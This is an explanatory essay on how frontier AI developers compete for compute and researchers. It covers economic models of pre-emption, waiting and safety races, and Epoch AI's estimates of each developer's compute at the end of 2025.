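# Competition for compute and talent among frontier AI developers, and the research strategies of large technology firms

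## The developers and how they obtain compute and researchers

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The five with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. They compete for customers and for two inputs that even very rich companies cannot get quickly. One is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power that run them. The other is the small number of researchers experienced in building models at this scale. A company short of either will struggle to do general-capability research, which is work meant to improve models across most intellectual tasks and not just in one product. Large technology firms, which have other big businesses to run, must also decide how much of their compute and staff to give to such research.

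### What a frontier model takes

Developers build a model in overlapping stages. Researchers start with experiments, training many small models to find out which changes to the method or data are worth making at full size. In pre-training, computers adjust the billions of numerical parameters in a neural network until it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. People and automated graders score its answers or supply better ones, and the developer adjusts the parameters again to favour the good answers. After release, the developer runs the finished model to produce answers for customers or its own staff, which is called inference.

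According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training mainly needs compute and data, while data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning need a lot of human labour. Much of that labour is labelling examples, and developers can hire many labellers. Researchers who can choose the experiments and tell a real improvement from a fluke are scarce, and they can't do much of that work without chips.

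Most of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. A developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

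Serving customers takes up more of this hardware than one might guess. When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input at once, a step limited by how fast they can calculate. They then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a trillion-parameter model on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, where each step means moving about 500 gigabytes. The operator answers many users in the same pass, so that one read of the parameters serves all of them. In the idealised version of this example, each extra user raises the rack's total output up to about 870 users, beyond which adding more only slows everyone's answers. If inputs grow from 8,000 tokens to 25,000, as they might when customers move from short questions to programming jobs, the limit drops to about 130 users. The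 same change lowers Epoch's estimate of what the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce from 20 billion tokens a second to 6 billion.

Developers use largely the same chips for research and for serving customers, so compute used for one is unavailable for the other. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Over several years the conflict eases, because revenue from customers finances more chips, but in any given month a developer is limited to the chips it already has running.

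Demand for compute is probably growing faster than supply. Epoch AI puts growth in the capacity to produce tokens at 3.4 times a year and, using rough proxies, growth in demand for them at around ten times. The shortage isn't universal, though. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups seemed to have rented more servers than they could use.

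Researchers choose where to work partly based on access to compute. A developer can hire them one at a time, buy their company, or make a licence-and-hire deal, in which it hires a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Google made such a deal in 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion, to rehire Noam Shazeer and bring in colleagues and technology from his start-up, Character.AI. He stayed less than two years. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a note in which Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. It is less clear whether he left because of the cut, since he praised Google and did not mention chips in the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026).

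### Who owns the data centres and who rents

OpenAI and Anthropic are specialised labs, meaning that their main business is developing general models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which has around a billion users, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, makes Grok. It was a specialised lab called xAI until it became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models inside Google, and Meta Superintelligence Labs does similar work inside Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

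Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute, hold shares in specialised labs and train large models of their own, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) rated those efforts as less mature than Google's or Meta's. Apple makes most of its money from devices. Since 2024 it has let people ask ChatGPT questions through its assistant, Siri.

A handful of very large data-centre operators, called hyperscalers, own most AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of its compute comes from its own TPUs. The other hyperscalers depend mostly on Nvidia.

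OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the tenant promises to pay, and other companies use that promise to raise money and build the data centers. This lets a young company reach the frontier without first accumulating as much capital as Google has.

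Developers that lease compute depend on suppliers that are also their rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from how it uses their machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's shareholders and customers. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between four makes of chip, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find sites and power and run the data centres for it. Anthropic still leases under this programme, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years.

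SpaceX owns most of its compute, mainly in the Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2026 it also began renting compute to other companies. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own lab, and it also rents capacity to Google. Meta owns a large stock of compute and has added capacity rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### From the Hinton auction to ChatGPT

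Technology companies were already bidding for AI researchers in 2012. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever showed that a large neural network running on graphics chips could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier methods. The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million. On a lawyer's advice, he instead formed a company with the two students and auctioned it that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up in London, sent bids by email. Google won the company, which had three employees and no product. The price was $44 million, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, a secondary account that draws on Metz's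 book.

Google offered Hinton computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

Google bought DeepMind as well, in 2014, which gave it two of the strongest groups in the field. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Musk and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, quarrelled over AI. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, and Sutskever left Google to direct its research. But donations could not pay for compute on Google's scale. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, which also became its cloud supplier. The two companies have since revised their terms more than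 once.

A year later OpenAI had a much better argument for buying chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. With enough data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss followed a simple curve:

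$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the compute used for training, and *C_c* a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude, and varying the network's proportions (its depth and width) across a wide range changed the loss by only a few per cent. A developer could therefore run small experiments and forecast the loss of a large training run.

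The formula is consistent with researchers mattering as much as chips. A new method that cuts the loss by 11% has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, and it is worth more to a developer that spends more on compute. The formula doesn't determine how far developers should scale up, because lower loss is only a proxy for usefulness, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recipe, recommending more training data for a given model size. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021.

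Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading labs had few customers to help cover their research costs. Hundreds of millions of people then began using ChatGPT and similar products, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, Epoch AI notes.

### Four yardsticks for hedging and all-in strategies

A firm follows an all-in strategy if it concentrates its resources on general capability through commitments that are hard to reverse. It hedges if it spreads its resources over several uses, research approaches or outside suppliers, so that no single outcome would ruin it. Executives tend to describe whatever they are doing as a full commitment, so it is better to judge a firm's strategy by things that can be counted, or at least estimated.

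1. The share of the firm's AI compute that goes to its frontier lab. A high share points to all-in. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. About half of Google's total goes to its cloud business, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements need a good part of the rest. The boundary is partly a matter of bookkeeping, because Google counts business customers' use of Gemini under cloud. At a specialised lab the share is close to 100% almost by definition, so this yardstick is mainly of use for large technology firms.

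2. Reliance on the firm's own models, or on rivals' models and shares. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own part of Anthropic and all use its models, which gives them something to fall back on if their own models disappoint. The size of the stake matters: Amazon has capped its holding at 12%, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the documents filed with the prospectus.

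3. The number of research approaches that the firm pursues in parallel. More approaches mean more hedging. Outsiders will find this the hardest of the four to measure, since firms rarely publish a list. A sensible rule is to count an approach only if it has its own staff and compute and could succeed where the main line of work fails; several sizes of one model count once.

4. Fixed commitments relative to revenue. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity, reports Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, though the money falls due only as they deliver it. That is 17 times Anthropic's revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It is also just under six years' revenue at the pace of the second quarter, when the company took in $11.6 billion.

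The last measure needs the most care. Two firms' compute commitments are comparable only if the totals include the same kinds of contract. Press totals for Anthropic run as high as $750 billion, a figure from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) that includes chip leases. Compute costs can also change quickly relative to revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had booked in advance. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use at little or no notice, so the ratio could rise again.

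A commitment is also less binding if someone else would take the capacity. SpaceX found a tenant for Colossus 1 when compute was short. In a slump, when a developer would most want to get out of its contracts, the other possible tenants would probably be trying to get out of theirs.

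## Economic models of racing, waiting and hedging

Whether a firm should sign commitments of this size depends on how much it would gain by being early and lose by being late. Economists have modelled that choice since the 1960s, mostly with patents in mind. Their models differ on whether an established company or a newcomer has more reason to invest, mostly because of a few assumptions about how research works and who can profit from it.

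### Replacement and pre-emption

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn if it invested minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveys the models that start from this definition. The oldest is a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who compared a monopolist, safe from any challenger, with a firm in a competitive industry that earns nothing from the old technology. Whichever of them makes the invention has exclusive use of it. If the invention is good enough to make the old technology irrelevant (Arrow called this drastic), either would earn the same profit from it, $\Pi_{new}$. But the monopolist would give up its existing profit, $\Pi_{old}$, so it gains less:

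$$\Pi_{new} - \Pi_{old} < \Pi_{new}$$

An established company gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces its own product, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a search company's advertising is worth 100 over the coming years, and an AI assistant that made search obsolete would be worth 120 to whoever owned it. The company would gain 20 by inventing the assistant, and a start-up would gain 120. If the research cost 50, the start-up would do it and the company wouldn't, even if their researchers were equally good.

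Arrow's monopolist never has to worry that someone else will make the invention. Gilbert himself, with David Newbery, dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and whoever spends more wins it for certain. An incumbent that loses must share the market. It will therefore spend up to $\Pi_M - \Pi_I$, its monopoly profit minus what it would earn alongside the entrant, while the entrant will spend up to its own profit after entry, $\Pi_E$. The incumbent outbids the entrant if

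$$\Pi_M > \Pi_I + \Pi_E$$

This holds whenever competition between the company and the start-up would lower the industry's total profit, as it usually does. Suppose now that people would keep using search alongside the assistant. The company would earn 130 if it owned both. If the start-up owned the assistant, the company would earn 60 and the start-up 50. The company would therefore pay up to 70 for the assistant, while the start-up would pay at most 50. Without the start-up, the assistant would be worth only 30 to the company. The company's advantage disappears if the assistant makes search obsolete, because then both would pay up to 120.

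Research rarely works like an auction, though. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied that if spending more only improves a firm's chance of success, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Let *V* be the value of making a drastic invention, and let $U_I$ and $U_E$ be what the incumbent and the entrant are worth while nobody has made it. Success is then worth less to the incumbent:

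$$V - U_I < V - U_E$$

The incumbent has less reason than the entrant to hurry because its old business keeps earning profits until someone develops the new technology. Gilbert notes that the incumbent can still invest more than the entrant if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. In some numerical examples of this case, the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

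A cruder calculation connects the three arguments. Suppose the search company thinks the start-up will succeed with probability *q* if the company does nothing. Securing the assistant is then worth 130 − [60*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 30 + 40*q* to the company and still 50 to the start-up, so the company has the stronger incentive only if *q* is above one half. If the assistant would make search obsolete, the company's gain is 20 + 100*q*, which is less than the start-up's 120 unless the start-up is certain to succeed. ChatGPT's release made it hard for search companies to believe that *q* was small.

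Arrow wrote about cheaper ways of making an existing product, but an AI assistant is a new product. This matters because a company that sells both the old product and the new one can charge customers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both products with an inventor that would compete against a seller of the old one. In its main example, the monopolist has the greater incentive to innovate if and only if the new product is of higher quality.

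The pre-emption argument also depends on a patent that keeps everyone else out. No patent stops a company from training a large language model, and several companies have reached the frontier at about the same time. A search company that spends heavily on models can improve its position among competitors, but it can't ensure that nobody else will build an assistant. For this reason alone, I expect pre-emption to be weaker in AI than in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

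A firm can also buy technology it didn't invent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if the winner can sell its patent, the firm that is better at research always wins the race and the incumbent has no need to pre-empt. AI firms can use licences and shareholdings in a similar way. A large technology firm with a mediocre lab may do better to pay for a specialised lab's models than to outspend it, so long as the lab is willing to sell and doesn't ask for most of the gain.

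### The value of waiting

The patent models mostly assume that the invention will be worth having, but a firm signing a ten-year lease for chips doesn't know whether it will be. If the firm can't undo the investment, committing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call that chance a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation to. Because the option has value, a positive expected profit isn't enough to justify committing.

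*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this reasoning to companies adopting AI, repeats a caution from earlier work that a decision made in stages is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, limited losses and a real choice to make when the time comes. The first condition is doubtful for a would-be frontier developer, because others may lease the chips and hire the researchers while it waits.

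Rivals also reduce the value of waiting by taking the market. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises models that combine this risk with the value of waiting. If leading is worth more than following, each firm wants to invest slightly before the other, so both bring their investments forward until leading has no advantage. But Tan cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which enough uncertainty makes both firms hold back, even though either could be beaten to the market.

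In a simple example of these trade-offs, a firm can commit 10 now to a market that has a 0.3 probability of turning out to be real. If it is real, it is worth 60 to a firm that committed early. A firm that waits learns whether the market is real and pays 10 only if it is, but it arrives second and gets a smaller prize, *F*. While it waits, it can also buy a stake in a rival for 2, which returns 12 if the market is real.

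| Choice | Net result if the market is real (0.3) | Net result if it isn't (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 50 | −10 | 8 |
| Wait | *F* − 10 | 0 | 0.3(*F* − 10) |
| Wait and buy the stake | *F* | −2 | 0.3*F* − 1.4 |

If arriving late carried no penalty, *F* would be 60 and waiting would be worth 15, nearly twice as much as committing. Committing is better only if 0.3(*F* − 10) is less than 8, so *F* must be below 36.7. The firm should therefore wait if a follower can expect at least 61% of the early firm's prize. The stake is worth 0.3 × 12 − 2 = 1.6, which lowers the threshold to 31.3.

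The example assumes that the firm cares only about expected value and doesn't discount the future, that it learns the truth for free by waiting, and that its own investment doesn't affect whether a market appears. It also assumes that the firm doesn't buy the stake if it commits. If it could buy the stake on the same terms, both sides of the comparison would rise by 1.6 and the threshold would return to 36.7. In practice, a rival's shares would probably pay less once the firm entered the market itself, whether early or late, so 31.3 probably overstates the stake's effect.

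The assumption that a latecomer still pays 10 looks the least safe for AI. If a shortage of chips and researchers doubles the late price to 20, waiting is worth 0.3(*F* − 20), and the threshold rises to 46.7, or 41.3 with the stake. Scarcity then encourages commitment more than the stake discourages it. Firms that commit early because they fear a shortage also take chips off the market, which can help cause the shortage.

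A pilot is another hedge. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a company that can pay a limited cost for a small trial, learn from it, and deploy fully only if that turns out to be profitable. For a large technology firm, the equivalent might be a small research group. If the group cost 1 and raised *F* by 5, it would add 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 to the value of waiting. The stake adds more, but with a research group the firm would have some people who knew how to use the chips when it bought them.

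The size of *F* depends on whether followers can catch up, and models differ on whether they can. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, experience raises a firm's chance of discovery, and even a tiny head start makes the follower give up if both firms would lose money by racing to the end. Gilbert discusses simulations by Doraszelski in which the follower sometimes spends more than the leader, because the leader can rely on what it already knows.

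### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste endangers everyone, not just the firm that commits too early. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

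Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than seeing a rival win. Against this, the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the probability of disaster. Gain and loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

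with full safety if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger altogether with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capability increases the risk of disaster. In the two-team case with *μ* and *e* at 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if everyone's capability is public. With public information, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so disaster is more likely when the race is close.

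Adding teams can raise or lower the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and with many teams a weak one is less likely to win. Under the formulas, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0% at *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, but raises it from 56% to 72% at *μ* = 1 and the same *e*.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this kind of race with scarce resources, such as compute, which firms divide between speed and safety. When a fixed total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and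 hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it can also make the race safer when the number of firms is below that cutoff. Above the cutoff, the effect on risk reverses. This complicates proposals to reduce risk by restricting chips.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the pressure. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, and going slower gives safety research more time. Let *V* here be the cumulative risk that a further month's delay would remove. Labs under a common rule accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab racing against others accepts it only if

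$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, and *π* is that prize's share of what the industry is worth. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month against 0.25% under the common rule. The labs then take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under the common rule they would take 69.

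These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. It also leaves out income from customers, which real developers need to pay for chips. Even the effect of extra labs depends on an assumption. If each new lab brings its own danger, research shares can fall as labs join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

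In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other, and each can stop permanently. A firm keeps going while another step would raise its profits proportionally faster than it adds to the risk of disaster. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, which is roughly what Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said about a pause. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If it takes them long enough to find out, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

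A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the firms pause and resume development while safety improves at a steady rate. Suppose profits would grow by 6% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Both firms would then be better off pacing themselves together if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than 3% a year. They may still race, because each could profit by pulling ahead. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk either outcome is, and at high risk only pacing is. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

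Information is therefore dangerous in the 2013 model, where a team can use it to work out how much safety it must give up to win. It is mostly helpful in these two models, where firms can respond over time, because it also lets one firm reward another for slowing down. But faster detection can still backfire when firms trust each other only moderately, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

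Tan reaches a much bleaker result. If a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, that harm cancels out when a firm compares leading with following, so no catastrophe is large enough to deter it from racing. This requires the danger to be the same whether or not the firm holds back, which is plausible if its rival will go ahead regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's restraint can lead its rival to stop, so the size of the risk matters again. Tan also assumes that the second firm gets almost nothing (*F* near zero in the earlier example), which is hard to reconcile with a market in which several developers sell competing models.

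Another objection is that customers pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to businesses that compete with one another. The supplier can profit from making the model safer even if accidents don't harm its own reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that competition should encourage spending to prevent many ordinary accidents, but argues that frontier developers still neglect research on rare catastrophes. This distinction seems right, because a customer can notice that a model deletes files but has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a disaster that would affect everyone.

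### Predictions that data could test

Several of the models predict the same response to ChatGPT's release, the obvious event to study, so that response can't distinguish between them. The release showed search companies that a rival could succeed, which strengthens the motive to pre-empt, and it showed everyone that a market existed. In the example above, raising the probability of a market from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the threshold for committing from 36.7 to 50, with no change in the rivalry. A sharp rise in Google's spending after 2022 would therefore be consistent with either pre-emption or greater confidence that a market existed.

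Comparing firms would do more to distinguish pre-emption from a response to news about the market. If pre-emption was the main force, companies that depend on search advertising should have shifted more of their compute to frontier research than companies whose existing profits AI didn't threaten. If firms were mostly responding to news, the shift should have been similar in both groups. The replacement effect also predicts that, given comparable technology, search companies were slower than newcomers to release assistants before 2022. Release dates are public, but it is difficult for outsiders to establish whether the firms had comparable technology.

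*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) separates these forces in the hard disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998, during the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated how far customers treated the two sizes as substitutes, calculated profits for different numbers of competitors, and inferred the cost of switching to the new size from firms' decisions (Igami 2011, an earlier version of the paper). He then simulated the industry with firms ignoring one incentive at a time. In the 2017 results, the loss of existing sales, known as the replacement effect, explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, even though incumbents had lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt. This is good evidence that the replacement effect can dominate. However, Igami had 18 years of data on many firms, while frontier AI has had only a handful of developers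 selling to a mass market for about four years.

The effect of a stake or licence should be easier to see, since firms disclose many of these deals. Salant's argument implies that a firm with secure access to a rival's models will spend less on its own. But simply comparing firms that have such access with firms that don't would be misleading, since a firm may buy a stake because its own lab is weak. A better test would track the same firm's research spending when its terms of access change for reasons unrelated to its lab.

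The evidence on the safety models so far comes from people playing games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, which fits the 2013 model's case of private information, where weaker teams take more risks. But the players had much less at stake than companies do. A better test would be whether developers shorten testing before a release when a rival has just overtaken them, which would require the dates when training ended as well as the release dates. Even these data could not confirm the models' disaster probabilities.

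## Filings and estimates: how much compute each developer uses

The pre-emption argument predicts which firms should have moved compute into frontier research, but no developer fully reports how much it uses. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres and SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips in its own, while Google and Meta have given only rough proportions. In September 2026, Epoch AI combined these disclosures with chip sales, press reports and some guesswork to estimate the total compute five developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Its estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the 8-bit arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

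| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
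| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's chip counts |

OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than DeepMind, but DeepMind could easily have had more. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

### From Google's chips to DeepMind's share

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates compute use. For Google, Epoch starts with the chips the company has bought, subtracts those not yet installed, and divides the rest between DeepMind and Google's other uses. It gives each input a range of plausible values, samples from those ranges, and repeats the calculation for each set of samples. It then calculates a median and an interval from the results.

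| Step | Median | 90% interval | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| TPUs owned | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| All chips owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | Sum |
| Share up and running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed delay of half a quarter to two quarters |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | Product |
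| Share used by Google Cloud | 50% | 45–55% | Disclosed by Google's parent, Alphabet |
| DeepMind's part of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Informed guess |
| DeepMind's part of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Informed guess |
| DeepMind's share of running chips | 46% | 32–67% | Calculated from the three shares above |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Product |

In millions, the medians give

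$$3.42 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57$$

which differs slightly from 1.58 because the median of many products isn't exactly the product of the medians.

Only the cloud share comes directly from Alphabet, and it is unclear whether its finance chief meant half the power, half the money or half the arithmetic capacity. The 69% looks low for a company that installs chips within months because Google was buying so fast that a large part of its stock was very new.

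Epoch had some evidence for both guesses. DeepMind's share of the cloud half is the compute that serves Gemini to business customers. Google probably sold less Gemini use to businesses than Anthropic sold of Claude, and Anthropic served its customers with under a million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind's share was probably below 50%. For the other half, Epoch looked at the item "Alphabet-level activities" in Alphabet's accounts, which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development.

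The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of Google's compute. If half of the total serves the cloud business, that would leave only about 10% for search, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

A better count of chips would not narrow the estimate much, because DeepMind's share of them is so uncertain. Even if Google had exactly 3.42 million H100-equivalents running, a share between 32% and 67% would give DeepMind anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million. The estimate for Meta also depends on an uncertain share. Epoch estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, had 74% of them running and gave 52% of those to its frontier lab, though it calls the 52% "vibe-sy". Epoch also adds about 90,000 rented from cloud companies.

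### Two estimates for OpenAI, and a rival's for Anthropic

OpenAI's total is easier to check, because Epoch could estimate it from both power and money. The power estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI added roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then calculates how many chips of each type that power could run. The mix matters because Nvidia's GB200 chip needs about 1.4 times the server power of an H100 but does about 2.5 times the arithmetic. This method gives a total of 1.74 million.

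The second method starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch fits a growth curve to the two totals to estimate OpenAI's annual spending rate at the end of December, then divides that rate by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. At $1.50 an hour, for example, $20 billion a year would rent about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This method gives a median of 1.64 million, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

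The two estimates differ by only 6% despite their very different inputs, but the methods may be less independent than they look. OpenAI didn't specify whether its 1.9 gigawatts covered only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch gives the first reading a 90% chance, partly because the second would produce a "surprisingly low" total of just over a million. The methods also agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

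The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number, because it was arguing in the same memo that its own computing infrastructure gave it a structural lead (Quartz, 2026). But the figure might be too high, since Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. Another explanation for the mismatch is that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

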